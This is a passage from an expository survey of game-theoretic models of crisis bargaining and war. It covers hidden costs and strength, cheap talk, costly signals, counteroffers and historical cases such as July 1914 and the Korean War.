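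The statistical evidence is mixed. Sechser reports that threats by states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to fail more often, which supports his argument. He also cites as support a database of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001, in which threats succeeded less often when the target had the military advantage. As stated, this counts against his argument, because it means that weaker states' threats failed more often.

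### Power and the existing division

When an offer is not an ultimatum, the responder can often keep what it already has instead of accepting or fighting. The balance of power then matters a great deal, because the responder will compare what it expects to get from war with its current share.

Suppose a responder has a 50 percent chance of winning and a cost of war between 0 and 0.4, and that war would cost the proposer 0.1. If the responder already holds half the prize, no type wants to fight, so the proposer offers nothing. If the responder holds 0.45, types with costs below 0.05 would rather fight than keep that share. The proposer could concede enough to satisfy them, but they make up only 12.5 percent of possible responders, and it would have to give the others the same concession. It therefore offers nothing and accepts a 12.5 percent risk of war. If the responder holds 0.40, the proposer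 again offers nothing, and the risk is 25 percent. If the responder holds less than 0.35, the proposer concedes just enough to raise that share to 0.35, which leaves the risk at 37.5 percent.

Powell's 1996 article on stability and the distribution of power reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the sides can exchange many offers. War is least likely when the existing division matches the balance of power, and more likely as the mismatch grows. This contradicts two older views, that an even balance keeps the peace and that one side's dominance does. Equal power is safe in the model if the two sides hold equal shares, but dangerous if one of them holds nearly everything.

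*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) also finds that war is more likely when a powerful state holds a small share, but for a different reason. Fighting takes time, and during a war each side keeps what it holds. An impatient state may therefore prefer a war it will probably lose to a settlement that makes it give up some of its share immediately. This makes war more likely when the powerful state with the small share is also the more patient one. There may then be no settlement that satisfies both sides, even if neither is hiding anything.

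### When a refusal is bad news

A proposer that is unsure of the responder's strength is also unsure of its own prospects in a war. This made no difference to the threshold for taking a risk when there were only two types of responder, but it can make war twice as likely when there is a range of types.

Suppose two proposers would each lose 0.1 in a war. The first knows that the odds are even but thinks the responder's cost could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The second knows that the responder's cost is 0.1 but thinks its own chance of winning could be anything from 30 to 70 percent. In both cases, the most the responder will concede varies over a range of 0.4, and a war with the toughest possible responder would destroy 0.2. Yet the best demand carries a 25 percent chance of war for the first proposer and a 50 percent chance for the second.

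The difference arises because a higher demand provokes different responders in the two cases. As the first proposer asks for more, it starts to provoke responders with higher costs. Wars with them destroy more, so it has a growing reason to stop. As the second asks for more, it starts to provoke weaker responders, and it expects to do better against them. Each of those wars still destroys only 0.2, so it raises its demand further before stopping. The two-type example doesn't show this because only the tough type ever fights.

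Both proposers learn from a refusal that they face a relatively tough opponent. War is still worth 0.4 to the first proposer. Before making its offer, the second proposer put its chance of winning at 50 percent. Its best demand is 0.6, and the only responders that refuse it are those strong enough to hold the proposer's chance of winning below 50 percent. After a refusal, that chance is between 30 and 50 percent, or 40 percent on average, so war is now worth 0.3 to the second proposer.

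How much a refusal lowers the proposer's estimate depends on what the responder refused. If the second proposer had demanded 0.5, a refusal would have lowered its estimate to 35 percent, because only the strongest responders turn down such a modest demand. If it had demanded 0.8, every type would have refused, so the proposer would have learned nothing.

Fearon could not find this reasoning in the diplomatic record. He took its absence as a sign that hidden strength is seldom a major factor, but it may instead be that leaders fail to draw the inference when they should, which would make them overconfident going into wars. We can't tell from its absence which explanation is right.

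Uncertainty about strength does seem to arise. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), give the example of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. After 1967, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. In the 1930s, by contrast, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims but had fairly good information about German armaments.

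### Can any bargaining rules guarantee peace?

The results so far depend on who makes the offers and what happens after a refusal. Real crises have no such fixed rules, so Fey and Ramsay look for results that hold whatever the rules are. They assume only that bargaining ends in either a settlement or a war, and that each side can always fight rather than accept a deal it expects to be worse.

The proof uses the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, we can construct a machine to which each side reports its type, and which then imposes the outcome those types would have reached in that equilibrium. Since neither side could gain by acting like another type in the original procedure, neither can gain by lying to the machine. Any outcome that bargaining can produce in equilibrium can therefore also be produced by a machine to which both sides tell the truth. If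 no such machine can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can.

A bargaining procedure that always produced peace would have to give a side the same share on average, however tough that side was. If it gave tough types more, soft types would claim to be tough, since they would face no risk of war for doing so. A side can therefore gain from being tougher only if there is some chance of war.

When the sides know the odds of winning and only their costs are hidden, this requirement is easy to meet. An arbitrator could propose that each side receive a share equal to its chance of winning. Every type would accept, because war would give it the same share on average minus some cost, so hidden costs don't make war unavoidable. If the sides' costs might be as low as zero, this is the only division, on average, that can guarantee peace. In the ultimatum, war happens because the proposer can do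 better on average than the arbitrator's division by demanding more and risking rejection.

Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equally matched sides have even odds, so a strong side that doesn't know its opponent's type expects to win 65 percent of the time. To guarantee peace, each side's average share must satisfy its strong type, and its weak type must get the same average share. If each side's losses from war equal 5 percent of the prize, each side needs an average of 60 percent, and together they need 120 percent.

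No bargaining rules can solve this. A strong side might learn about its opponent from the offers it receives, but its revised estimates of its chance of winning must still average 65 percent. The two sides can always reach peace only if their combined costs are at least 0.3. With costs of 0.15 each, for example, both strong types would accept an equal split. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when strength is hidden and the combined costs of war are below a certain level, every procedure that lets the sides reject a deal and fight carries some risk of war. That level is the sum of the two strongest types' expected chances of winning, minus 1.

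Costs above this level make peace possible but don't ensure it, because the rules in use may still encourage a gamble. In the earlier example, where the proposer put its chances between 30 and 70 percent, the combined costs were 0.2. That is just high enough for an arbitrator to keep the peace by giving the proposer 0.4 and the responder 0.6, but under an ultimatum the same two sides go to war half the time. Fey and Ramsay show that in such an ultimatum, the proposer plays safe only if the combined costs are at least as large as the full range of possible odds, which here is 0.4.

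If the costs of war are too low, an outside party could make up the difference. In the example where war costs each side 0.05, a great power or an international organisation would have to add 0.2 to the prize, a fifth of its value, for each side to receive 0.60. Fey and Ramsay note that when the costs of war are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

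## Can the opponent simply say how tough it is?

A tough responder could prevent a war by convincing the proposer that it is tough, because the proposer would then make the safe demand. But a soft responder also wants the proposer to think it is tough. In the two-type example with unknown resolve, where both types are equally likely, the proposer demands 0.9 of the prize and a soft responder keeps 0.1. If the proposer believed claims of toughness, a soft responder could claim to be tough, face a demand of 0.6 and keep 0.4 instead.

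Every responder, soft or tough, would therefore claim to be tough, so the proposer would learn nothing from the claim. It would still think the two types equally likely and demand 0.9, and half of its demands would still lead to war.

Game theorists call an opponent's claims about its own toughness cheap talk. The opponent can make them without penalty or commitment, and the proposer can't check them. Verifiable evidence would be more credible, but nobody can inspect how much a government is willing to suffer.

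### Fearon's proof

Fearon proves a general version of this result. In his model, the responder learns its cost of war, which is one of a finite number of nonnegative values. It then makes one of many possible announcements, none of which affects either side's payoffs, and the proposer issues the usual ultimatum. Fearon assumes that the proposer has a single best demand when it hears nothing. He shows that in any equilibrium where the proposer doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes this same demand whatever the responder announces. The overall risk of war is the same as if the responder had stayed silent.

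The proof starts from the fact that the proposer never makes a demand that is certain to bring war. The proposer could get p by making a demand that every type accepts, whereas war is worth p - a to it.

Suppose the proposer demanded 0.6 after one announcement, A, and 0.8 after another, B. Some responders that announce B must be willing to accept 0.8, because otherwise the demand would certainly lead to war. But any responder willing to accept 0.8 would rather face a demand of 0.6, so it would announce A instead. Only responders that refuse 0.8 would then announce B, which is a contradiction. The demand must therefore be the same after every announcement.

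This demand must be the proposer's best choice after each announcement, given what the proposer then believes. Those beliefs, weighted by how often responders make each announcement, average out to the proposer's initial beliefs. A demand that is best after every announcement is therefore also best for a proposer that has heard nothing, and by assumption there is only one such demand.

Talk can still change what the proposer believes. In the two-type example, suppose that all tough responders and 80 percent of soft ones threaten to fight, while the other soft ones admit that they won't. After a threat, the chance that the responder is soft falls from 50 to about 44 percent. That is above the 40 percent threshold, so the proposer demands 0.9 anyway. The risk of war is 56 percent after a threat and zero after an admission, but the overall risk remains 50 percent.

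Fearon conjectured that there are no equilibria in which the proposer picks its demand at random. He found no counterexample but had no proof. In the two-type example, we can rule them out directly. The proposer would randomise only if it thought the chance of a soft responder was exactly 40 percent, since only then are its two demands equally good. Soft responders would choose whichever announcement gave them the best chance of the safe demand, so every announcement they used would have to give the same chance. No announcement could come from tough responders alone, because the proposer would always answer it with the safe demand and soft responders would copy it. The proposer would therefore have to put the chance of a soft responder at exactly 40 percent after every announcement. This is impossible because its beliefs must average out to the original 50 percent.

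### Warnings in July 1914

Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In fact, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, but Russia would have issued the same warning if it had been bluffing. German leaders had already discounted such warnings. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

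The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried about the same problem in reverse. On 26 July he told an assistant that Britain and France might back Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing.

Bethmann also had reasons to conceal how firmly Germany supported Austria. If Germany looked like the aggressor, he could lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with its proposal for a conference. Fearon suggests that because of this, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

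Fearon's account draws on earlier histories, including Luigi Albertini's. He acknowledges that an important school of historians, citing Fritz Fischer as an example, believes German leaders wanted the war. If they did, believable warnings would have made less difference.

### Why a tough responder may not bother to prove it

If a tough responder could prove its toughness, the proposer would demand 0.6 and leave it 0.4, which is what the responder expects to get from war. The responder would gain nothing from the proof, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 to provide it. But a soft responder would give up as much as 0.3 to pass as tough.

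The proposer gets the whole benefit of identifying the responder's type. If it knew the type, it would get 0.9 from soft responders and 0.6 from tough ones, an average of 0.75 instead of 0.65. The 0.10 difference is the average amount that war would destroy without this knowledge.

Under an ultimatum, a tough responder gains nothing from being recognized as tough unless the proposer then offers it more than its reservation value. A costly signal can identify tough responders only if they are willing to send it and soft ones are not, but here the soft responders are willing and the tough ones are not.

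Suppose instead that the two sides would split the saving from peace equally if the proposer knew the responder's type. A tough responder would then get 0.5 and a soft one 0.35. If the proposer mistook a tough responder for a soft one, the responder would refuse the offer of 0.35 and expect 0.4 from war. A tough responder therefore gains 0.1 from being recognized, so it now has a reason to prove that it is tough.

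However, a responder can't show that it is tough simply by spending money. A soft responder would gain 0.15 by passing as tough, so any sum large enough to deter it from bluffing would be more than a tough responder would pay. Sending the signal has to hurt soft responders more than tough ones.

A risk of war has this property. Suppose the responder can start a confrontation that might escalate to war before the two sides settle. War would leave a soft responder 0.4 worse off than an equal share of the prize would, but a tough one only 0.1 worse off. If the confrontation carries a 37.5 percent risk of war, a soft responder that starts one gets 0.35 on average, no more than it would get by admitting that it is soft. A tough responder gets about 0.46, more than the 0.4 it would expect if the proposer thought it was soft.

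### How costly signals can cause wars

Fearon lists five common ways to make a threat costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home not to follow through. A leader who intends to fight doesn't expect to suffer that political damage, whereas one who is bluffing must either suffer it or fight an unwanted war. Fearon notes that this last method goes beyond his basic model, which treats each state as a single actor with no public to answer to.

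In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) distinguishes between signals that sink costs and signals that tie hands. A sunk cost is one that a state pays whatever happens next. It can show that the state cares about the prize, but it doesn't change whether the state would later prefer to fight. A public threat ties a leader's hands by making it worse for the leader to back down. Fearon had argued in 1994 that the expense of mobilising is too small to reveal much about resolve. Slantchev replies that mobilising not only costs money but also improves a state's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive.

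For example, suppose a responder would get 0.3 by giving in and 0.25 by fighting, so its threat to fight isn't credible. If it spends 0.1 on mobilising its army and this raises its chance of winning by 0.2, giving in is now worth 0.2 and fighting 0.35. The responder has made itself tougher, and a proposer that can see the army doesn't have to rely on the responder's claim.

But the proposer can mobilise too. If it matches the responder's mobilisation and restores the original odds, fighting is worth only 0.15 to the responder, which would rather give in. If the proposer undoes only half of the responder's gain, fighting is still worth 0.25 to the responder and giving in only 0.2. Slantchev finds that when a state is unsure of its opponent's resolve, it may mobilise enough to commit itself to fighting but too little to make the other side back down. Both sides may then prefer war to giving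 in. He also finds that some states mobilise as a bluff, contrary to models in which a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

Signals can therefore cause wars that would not otherwise have happened. In the example with the confrontation, suppose the proposer is 90 percent sure the responder is tough. It would make the safe demand under an ultimatum, and there would be no war. But if the sides split the saving and the proposer takes silence as a sign of softness, every tough responder has to start a confrontation, and the overall risk of war is about 34 percent. An equal split of the prize would have satisfied both types without any risk.

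Fearon thinks something similar happened in 1914. Leaders believed that whoever attacked first would have a large advantage, which left fewer settlements that both sides would keep to. As a result, relatively few costly signals were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

A state can also fight to send a signal. A small state may resist a much larger one, even though it expects to lose, to show others how hard it is to subdue. Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as possible examples.

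### Why a strong state may want to look weak

So far, every responder has wanted the proposer to think it is tough. A state that expects to fight may instead want to hide its strength, so that its opponent doesn't prepare for it. Fearon's main example is Japan before the war of 1904. Japan's intelligence service had given its leaders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army.

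During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Fearon reports that almost all the historians who had studied the case closely thought Japan was willing to compromise if Russia was. Russia conceded little, because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Telling them how good the Japanese army was wouldn't have helped, since they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have been more convincing and might have produced a compromise, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work.

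Fearon wrote in 1995 that nobody had fully worked out the theory behind this kind of concealment. Slantchev provides one version in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). In his model, unlike Fearon's, the side that knows its own strength makes the demand. An opponent that refuses the demand can pay to arm before the war begins, which is worth the cost against a strong state but not against a weak one. A strong state therefore wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they fight.

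For example, suppose a strong state would win 90 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 70 percent against one that has armed. A weak state would win 30 or 25 percent of the time. War costs each side 0.05 and arming costs the opponent 0.08, so the opponent arms only if it thinks the state is more than 20 percent likely to be strong. If it starts out thinking the two types equally likely, the model has an equilibrium like this:

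| | Demand of 0.47 | Demand of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| States that make it | All weak states and a quarter of strong ones | Three quarters of strong states |
| Chance that the opponent refuses | 50% | 94% |
| Does the opponent arm before fighting? | No | Yes |
| Strong state's chance of winning the war | 90% | 70% |
| Strong state's average payoff | 0.66 | 0.66 |

A strong state can demand a lot, which reveals its strength and almost always leads to war against a prepared opponent. Or it can ask for as little as a weak state would, in which case it gets a poor settlement half the time and launches a surprise attack the other half. This deception is rarer when surprise gives a larger advantage, because the opponent needs less suspicion to arm. If arming would cut the strong state's chance of winning to 60 percent rather than to 70, strong states pretend to be weak only about 14 percent of the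 time.

Slantchev uses the model to explain China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from unifying Korea, but it moved more than 300,000 troops into the North in secret, marching at night and hiding by day. In late November the American command thought it faced no more than about 70,000. A visible deployment might have deterred the American advance, but it would also have exposed the troops to air attack. American officials took the lack of visible preparation as a sign that China wasn't serious. In Slantchev's model that inference is unsafe, because a strong opponent may be keeping quiet on purpose. He acknowledges that some scholars think the Chinese threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted to fight.

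### When costless statements do inform

Cheap talk can work when the two sides want some of the same things. The economists Farrell and Rabin give the example of an employer deciding whether to offer Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Both prefer that she take the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding one if it is low, so she has no reason to lie about her ability. In an ultimatum, by contrast, every responder that might accept wants the smallest possible demand.

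Fearon mentions an exception to his result when two sides deal with each other often enough in similar situations, because a state that lies now can lose credibility later. In other models, which change one of his assumptions, talk can convey information within a single crisis.

One assumption is that the target of a threat can only give in or stand firm. In Trager (2010), *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, the target can also arm, find new allies or attack first. Making a threat is therefore dangerous even though it requires no resources, so a state that cares little about the issue may prefer to keep quiet. In one numerical example, the target initially puts the chance that the other state would fight over the issue at 14 percent. A threat raises that estimate to 31 percent, and the target then backs down 66 percent of the time. Without a threat, the estimate falls to zero and the target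 never backs down. When the target's preparations have no effect, threats have no influence, much as in Fearon's model.

Trager's main case is a private exchange in 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it couldn't promise to stay neutral. This risked pushing Russia towards an alliance with France, and Russia took the reply seriously because Germany had accepted that risk. But if a threat seems too likely to make the target prepare, even a resolved state may say nothing and attack by surprise. Trager suggests this is why Israel gave no direct warning before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Some wars in his model happen because a state kept quiet when a threat would have made its opponent back down.

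Fearon also assumes that the game without talk has only one equilibrium. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) and a 2011 model by Ramsay drop this assumption. Both represent bargaining as a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. This game has several equilibria, and what the two sides say beforehand can affect which one they play. According to Fearon, talk in Farrell and Gibbons's model can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously, which affects the terms of trade.

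*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) stays closer to Fearon's model. One state says what it wants, its opponent chooses one of three concessions, and the first state then decides whether to fight. Unlike in Fearon's model, neither side knows how resolved the other is. The first state might be willing to accept a small concession or might insist on a medium or large one. Some opponents would rather fight than make a medium or large concession.

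Suppose a soft state values the small, medium and large concessions at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the opponent would make the large concession to avoid war, a 60 percent chance that it would go no higher than the medium one, and a 30 percent chance that it would offer only the small one. If the soft state asks for the medium concession, it gets 0.41 on average. If it poses as the toughest type and asks for the large one, it usually ends up with the small one and averages only 0.26. It therefore does better to admit that it would compromise. Only the toughest states ask for the large concession, so the opponent can believe them. But if there were a 50 percent chance that the opponent would make the large concession and a 20 percent chance that it would stop at the medium one, exaggerating would get the soft state 0.50 on average instead of 0.41, and talk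 would again be uninformative.

Trager applies this to the Gulf War. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which would have forced the Iraqi army to leave equipment behind. Iraq was much less likely to accept the shorter deadline, so the demand made sense only if weakening the Iraqi army was worth fighting for. Trager notes that governments always have other evidence about an opponent's intentions, so the demand was only one of the signals available to Iraq.

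In the three-concession model there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war, whereas in Fearon's model there always is one. But Trager shows that talk can also be informative when the prize is divisible and such a settlement always exists. For talk to be informative in that case, a compromise has to leave the state that asks for it better off than war would, and a larger demand has to be more likely to fail. An ultimatum doesn't meet the first condition, because if a responder admitted that it would settle for less, the proposer would raise its demand until the responder was no better off than if it had fought.

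## Does the risk disappear if the two sides can make counteroffers?

Leventoğlu and Tarar object that the risk-return tradeoff results from the rules of an ultimatum, under which the responder can only accept or fight. In most negotiations, the responder could ask for more instead.

States in a crisis often exchange several offers. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several offers and counteroffers, Germany accepted much less, and there was no war. Six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme began in 2003 and led to an agreement in 2007 after a number of offers. The tradeoff also looks odd in theory. Both sides know that some deal is better for them than war, so it isn't clear why either would stop negotiating before finding it.

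### Powell's alternating offers

Powell had already tried to answer this objection. His model in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* builds on a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts. Powell adds the option of war and an existing division of the pie, which lasts until the two sides agree or fight. A side that receives an offer can accept it, fight, or make a counteroffer in the next round.

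Because war is costly, at most one side can prefer it to the existing division. Powell calls that side dissatisfied. Here the responder is dissatisfied and the proposer is satisfied. In a lawsuit, for example, only the plaintiff can be dissatisfied, because only the plaintiff can hope to gain by going to court.

The discount factor, δ, measures how patient a side is. A side gives the current round a weight of 1 - δ and everything after it a weight of δ. When δ is 0.5, the current round matters as much as the whole future.

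Although both sides can make counteroffers, Powell's game has only one equilibrium outcome. The satisfied side opens with the offer it would have made in an ultimatum, and the dissatisfied side either accepts it or fights. Powell describes this as a kind of "bargaining shutdown". He notes that it is surprising, because bargaining games usually have many equilibria when the side with private information can also make offers.

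The $100 example, in which war is worth $30 to each side, shows why the responder makes no counteroffer. Suppose the responder holds $10, δ is 0.5 for both sides, and neither side has private information. If the responder makes a counteroffer, the proposer can reject it, keep its $90 for another round and then settle by offering $30. That gives the proposer $90 now and $70 afterwards, or $80 on average, so it will reject any counteroffer that leaves it less than $80. The responder can get at most $20 from a counteroffer, and it receives only $10 until it makes one, so it does better to fight at once for $30.

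Much the same happens when the responder's cost of war is hidden. The proposer never needs to concede more than what war is worth to the toughest type that might make a counteroffer, so that type would gain nothing by waiting and prefers to fight immediately. The next toughest type is then in the same position, and so on, until no dissatisfied type is willing to make a counteroffer.

### When either side can fight at any time

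Leventoğlu and Tarar noticed that, strangely, the responder in this result asks for $20 when war is worth $30 to it. It does so because, in Powell's model, a side can fight only in rounds when the other side makes the offer. If the proposer rejects a counteroffer, the responder has to wait until the next round to go to war. The proposer can exploit that delay, which gives it all the bargaining power even though the two sides take turns.

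Their own model changes only this rule, letting either side fight in any round. A responder can now answer a rejected counteroffer with war, which would leave the proposer with $30. The proposer will therefore accept any counteroffer that leaves it at least $30, so the responder can ask for $70 instead of $20. The proposer also has to offer $40 at the start instead of $30, because a responder that held out for one round would have $10 now and $70 afterwards, an average of $40.

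The threat to fight is credible here. If the responder did not fight after a rejection, it would get $10 for one round and then $40, an average of only $25.

### How patient the responder has to be

Now suppose the proposer doesn't know how resolved the responder is, as in the two-type example where war is worth 0.4 to the proposer, 0.4 to a tough responder and 0.1 to a soft one. Suppose also that the responder currently holds none of the prize. It can get at most 0.6 through bargaining, because the proposer would rather fight than accept less than 0.4.

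A tough responder that receives a poor offer can fight, which is worth 0.4, or wait a round for at most 0.6, which is worth 0.6δ today. If δ is below two thirds, it fights even if it would get the full 0.6 next round, so the risk-return tradeoff is unavoidable.

Counteroffers can still make the gamble less attractive. If δ is 0.4, a soft responder is patient enough to hold out for 0.6 in the next round, so it won't accept less than 0.24 now. This lowers the proposer's risky demand from 0.9 to 0.76. If the two types are equally likely, that demand earns the proposer 0.58 on average, so the proposer prefers the safe 0.6.

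When δ is above two thirds, Leventoğlu and Tarar find equilibria in which nobody fights, whatever the proposer believes about the responder. Both types would reject a poor offer and make a counteroffer. The proposer knows this, so it offers 0.6δ at the start and both types accept. If the proposer is less patient than the responder, it makes a lower offer and concedes 0.6 one round later, because it prefers to keep the existing division a little longer.

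The risky outcome remains possible as well. When both sides have a δ of 0.9 and the two types are equally likely, the possibilities are:

| | Ultimatum | Counteroffers, risky equilibrium | Counteroffers, peaceful equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's first demand | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Chance of war | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Proposer's average payoff | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Soft responder's payoff | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
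| Tough responder's payoff | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The risky and peaceful equilibria have the same rules and differ only in expectations. In the risky one, a tough responder fights because the proposer would take a counteroffer as a sign of softness, and the responder would then get only about 0.12 in the next round. In the peaceful one, the proposer expects either type to hold out for 0.6.

In the peaceful equilibrium, the proposer gets 0.46, which is less than the 0.6 it could have had by making the safe demand in an ultimatum. Both types of responder prefer this equilibrium and the proposer prefers the risky one, so we can't choose between them by asking which is better for everyone.

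Leventoğlu and Tarar consider the peaceful equilibrium more plausible. The risky one requires a tough responder to expect no benefit from further bargaining. If it expected to get 0.45 in the next round instead of the 0.4 that war is worth, it would wait whenever δ was above 0.89. If it expected only 0.41, it would still wait if δ was above about 0.98. This is a reasonable argument about what very patient sides would come to expect, but it doesn't rule out the risky equilibrium.

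### What makes a side impatient

A leader who may soon lose power has little reason to wait for better terms. Suppose a leader has an even chance of losing office each year and cares only about what happens while in office. If the two sides exchange offers once a year, δ is 0.5, and a tough responder's leader would fight rather than wait. If they exchange offers every month, δ is about 0.94, and a peaceful equilibrium exists.

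Leventoğlu and Tarar conclude that hidden information leads to war only when combined with another factor, such as a leader's political weakness, slow communication, or an opponent that mobilises during the talks. They suggest that mediators shorten the time between rounds and press for deals that give both sides some of the savings from peace.

Their formal results cover a responder with two possible costs of war and a proposer whose cost is known. They argue, without a full proof, that the same should hold when both sides' costs could take many values. Both sides would still prefer certain deals to war whatever their costs, including a division that matches the odds of winning, and their expectations should eventually settle on one of these deals.

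This reasoning doesn't apply when strength is hidden. Fey and Ramsay's result also covers procedures with counteroffers, so if the costs of war are low enough, even very patient sides can't remove the risk.

### Why long negotiations can end like ultimatums

Fey and Kenkel look for what the outcomes of a very large class of bargaining games have in common, rather than comparing particular sets of rules. The games may include any sequence of offers, counteroffers and statements that don't themselves affect payoffs. Only the responder has private information, either side can always fight, and nothing that happens during the bargaining changes the value of war. For now, also assume that a settlement divides the whole prize, so delay wastes none of it.

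All types that settle must get the same terms. If one type settled for 0.3 of the prize and another for 0.4, the first could bargain exactly as the second does and get 0.4 instead. It would do so because a share of the prize is worth the same to every type. Fey and Kenkel credit this point to the political scientist Jeffrey Banks's *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990).

If a tough type settles, every softer type must settle too. A tough type accepts a settlement only if it is at least as good as war. A softer type expects less from war, so rather than fight, it would imitate the tough type and get the same settlement. Banks proved more generally that in any equilibrium, a tougher type runs at least as high a risk of war as a softer one.

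If neither side randomises and nothing in the bargaining depends on chance, each type either settles for certain or fights for certain. There must be a cutoff, with all softer types settling and all tougher types fighting.

When there is a continuous range of types and some of them fight, the cutoff also determines the terms of the settlement. The settlement must give the responder exactly what the cutoff type expects from war. If it gave more, slightly tougher types would want to settle too, and if it gave less, slightly softer types would fight.

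This is what happens after an ultimatum. For every pure-strategy equilibrium of every game in the class, there is an ultimatum with the same terms and the same risk of war.

In the earlier example where p is 0.5 and the responder's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, a demand of 0.60 carried a 25 percent chance of war. Fey and Kenkel's result implies that any negotiation in this class that leads to war 25 percent of the time must give the proposer 0.60 when it succeeds, no matter how many offers the sides exchange.

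The result doesn't prove that war has to happen, because it doesn't determine which ultimatum a negotiation will resemble, and some ultimatums carry no risk of war. Fey and Kenkel give the example of a game in which both sides name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the proposer gets what it asked for and the responder gets the rest. Otherwise they fight. With the same range of costs, this game has one equilibrium in which the proposer demands 0.50 and there is never a war, and another in which the proposer demands 0.70 and half of all responders fight. Each outcome matches that of an ultimatum.

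### The proposer's best procedure

War becomes more likely if the proposer can choose how to bargain. Fey and Kenkel prove that no procedure gives the proposer a higher average payoff than its best ultimatum, as long as either side can always choose to fight. In the example with a range of costs, the proposer would therefore choose an ultimatum with a 37.5 percent chance of war over any procedure that guaranteed peace.

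This result also covers procedures that involve chance, such as talks that might break down by accident. Tougher types still run at least as much risk as softer ones, so the proposer can do no better than it would by picking an ultimatum at random from some list, which can't earn more on average than the best ultimatum on that list.

Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, reaches the same conclusion when the responder can be one of two types, whether the proposer is unsure of the responder's cost of war or its strength.

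A proposer may be able to get the best available payoff without a formal ultimatum, since a longer negotiation can have the same outcome. If proposers always choose well, crises with and without ultimatums should be equally likely to end in war. Fey and Kenkel test this prediction on historical data.

### Why a refusal doesn't bring a better offer

Fey and Kenkel find that letting the proposer make a new offer in every round leads to the same outcome as a single ultimatum. In their game, the responder can accept each offer, fight, or wait for the next one. They assume that delay is costly and that only the responder's cost of war is hidden. The result matters because a proposer that has made a risky demand would like to avoid the war that follows a refusal, and if it could do so by making a better offer, its original ultimatum would be a bluff.

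Suppose that in the two-type example the proposer demands 0.9 and everyone expects it to reduce its demand to 0.6 after a refusal. A soft responder can take 0.1 now or wait one round for 0.4, and it waits unless it is very impatient. Both types therefore refuse the first demand, and the proposer learns nothing from the refusal. It still thinks the two types are equally likely and still prefers a demand of 0.9 to one of 0.6, so it has no reason to make the concession everyone expected.

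A tough responder has no reason to wait either, so it fights immediately. It can get 0.4 by fighting now, the proposer will never leave it more than that, and 0.4 is worth less after a delay. A responder that neither accepts nor fights reveals that it doesn't intend to fight, so the proposer can demand the entire prize in the next round. Soft responders foresee this and accept the first offer.

Earlier, a proposer whose offer was refused would gladly have settled for 0.55. It still would, but a reputation for doing so would encourage soft responders to refuse. The tough responder then fights before the proposer can offer better terms.

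### Why haggling over a price is different

A seller that doesn't know how much a buyer would pay can start with a high price and lower it over time. Suppose a buyer values a good at either 1 or 0.5, and a delay of one day reduces the value of any benefit by a fifth. The seller asks for 0.60 today and 0.50 tomorrow. A buyer with the higher value gains 0.40 by buying today. It would gain 0.50 by waiting, but the delay reduces that to 0.40, so it is just willing to pay the higher price. A buyer with the lower value waits, because today's price is more than the good is worth to it.

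Delay separates the buyers because they value the good differently, so an eager buyer loses more by waiting. Responders in a crisis differ in what they expect from war, but they all put the same value on a given share of the prize. If a soft responder prefers 0.3 of the prize today to 0.4 tomorrow, so does a tough one that plans to settle. So the proposer can't design a sequence of offers that soft types accept early and tough types accept late.

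But the economists John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser found in *Optimal Selling Strategies* (1983) that a seller does best to post one price and stick to it rather than haggle. Fey and Kenkel describe their own result as the equivalent for war. In the example, suppose 60 percent of buyers have the higher value. Asking for 0.60 and then 0.50 earns the seller 0.52 on average, counting the cost of delay. A fixed price of 1 earns 0.60, even though it turns away 40 percent of buyers.

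A seller may find it hard to keep to that price, because after a buyer refuses, the seller would like to sell at 0.50. A buyer who expects this has a reason to refuse. The proposer in Fey and Kenkel's model doesn't face this temptation, because the tough types that refuse its offer are already fighting.

### How the two results fit together

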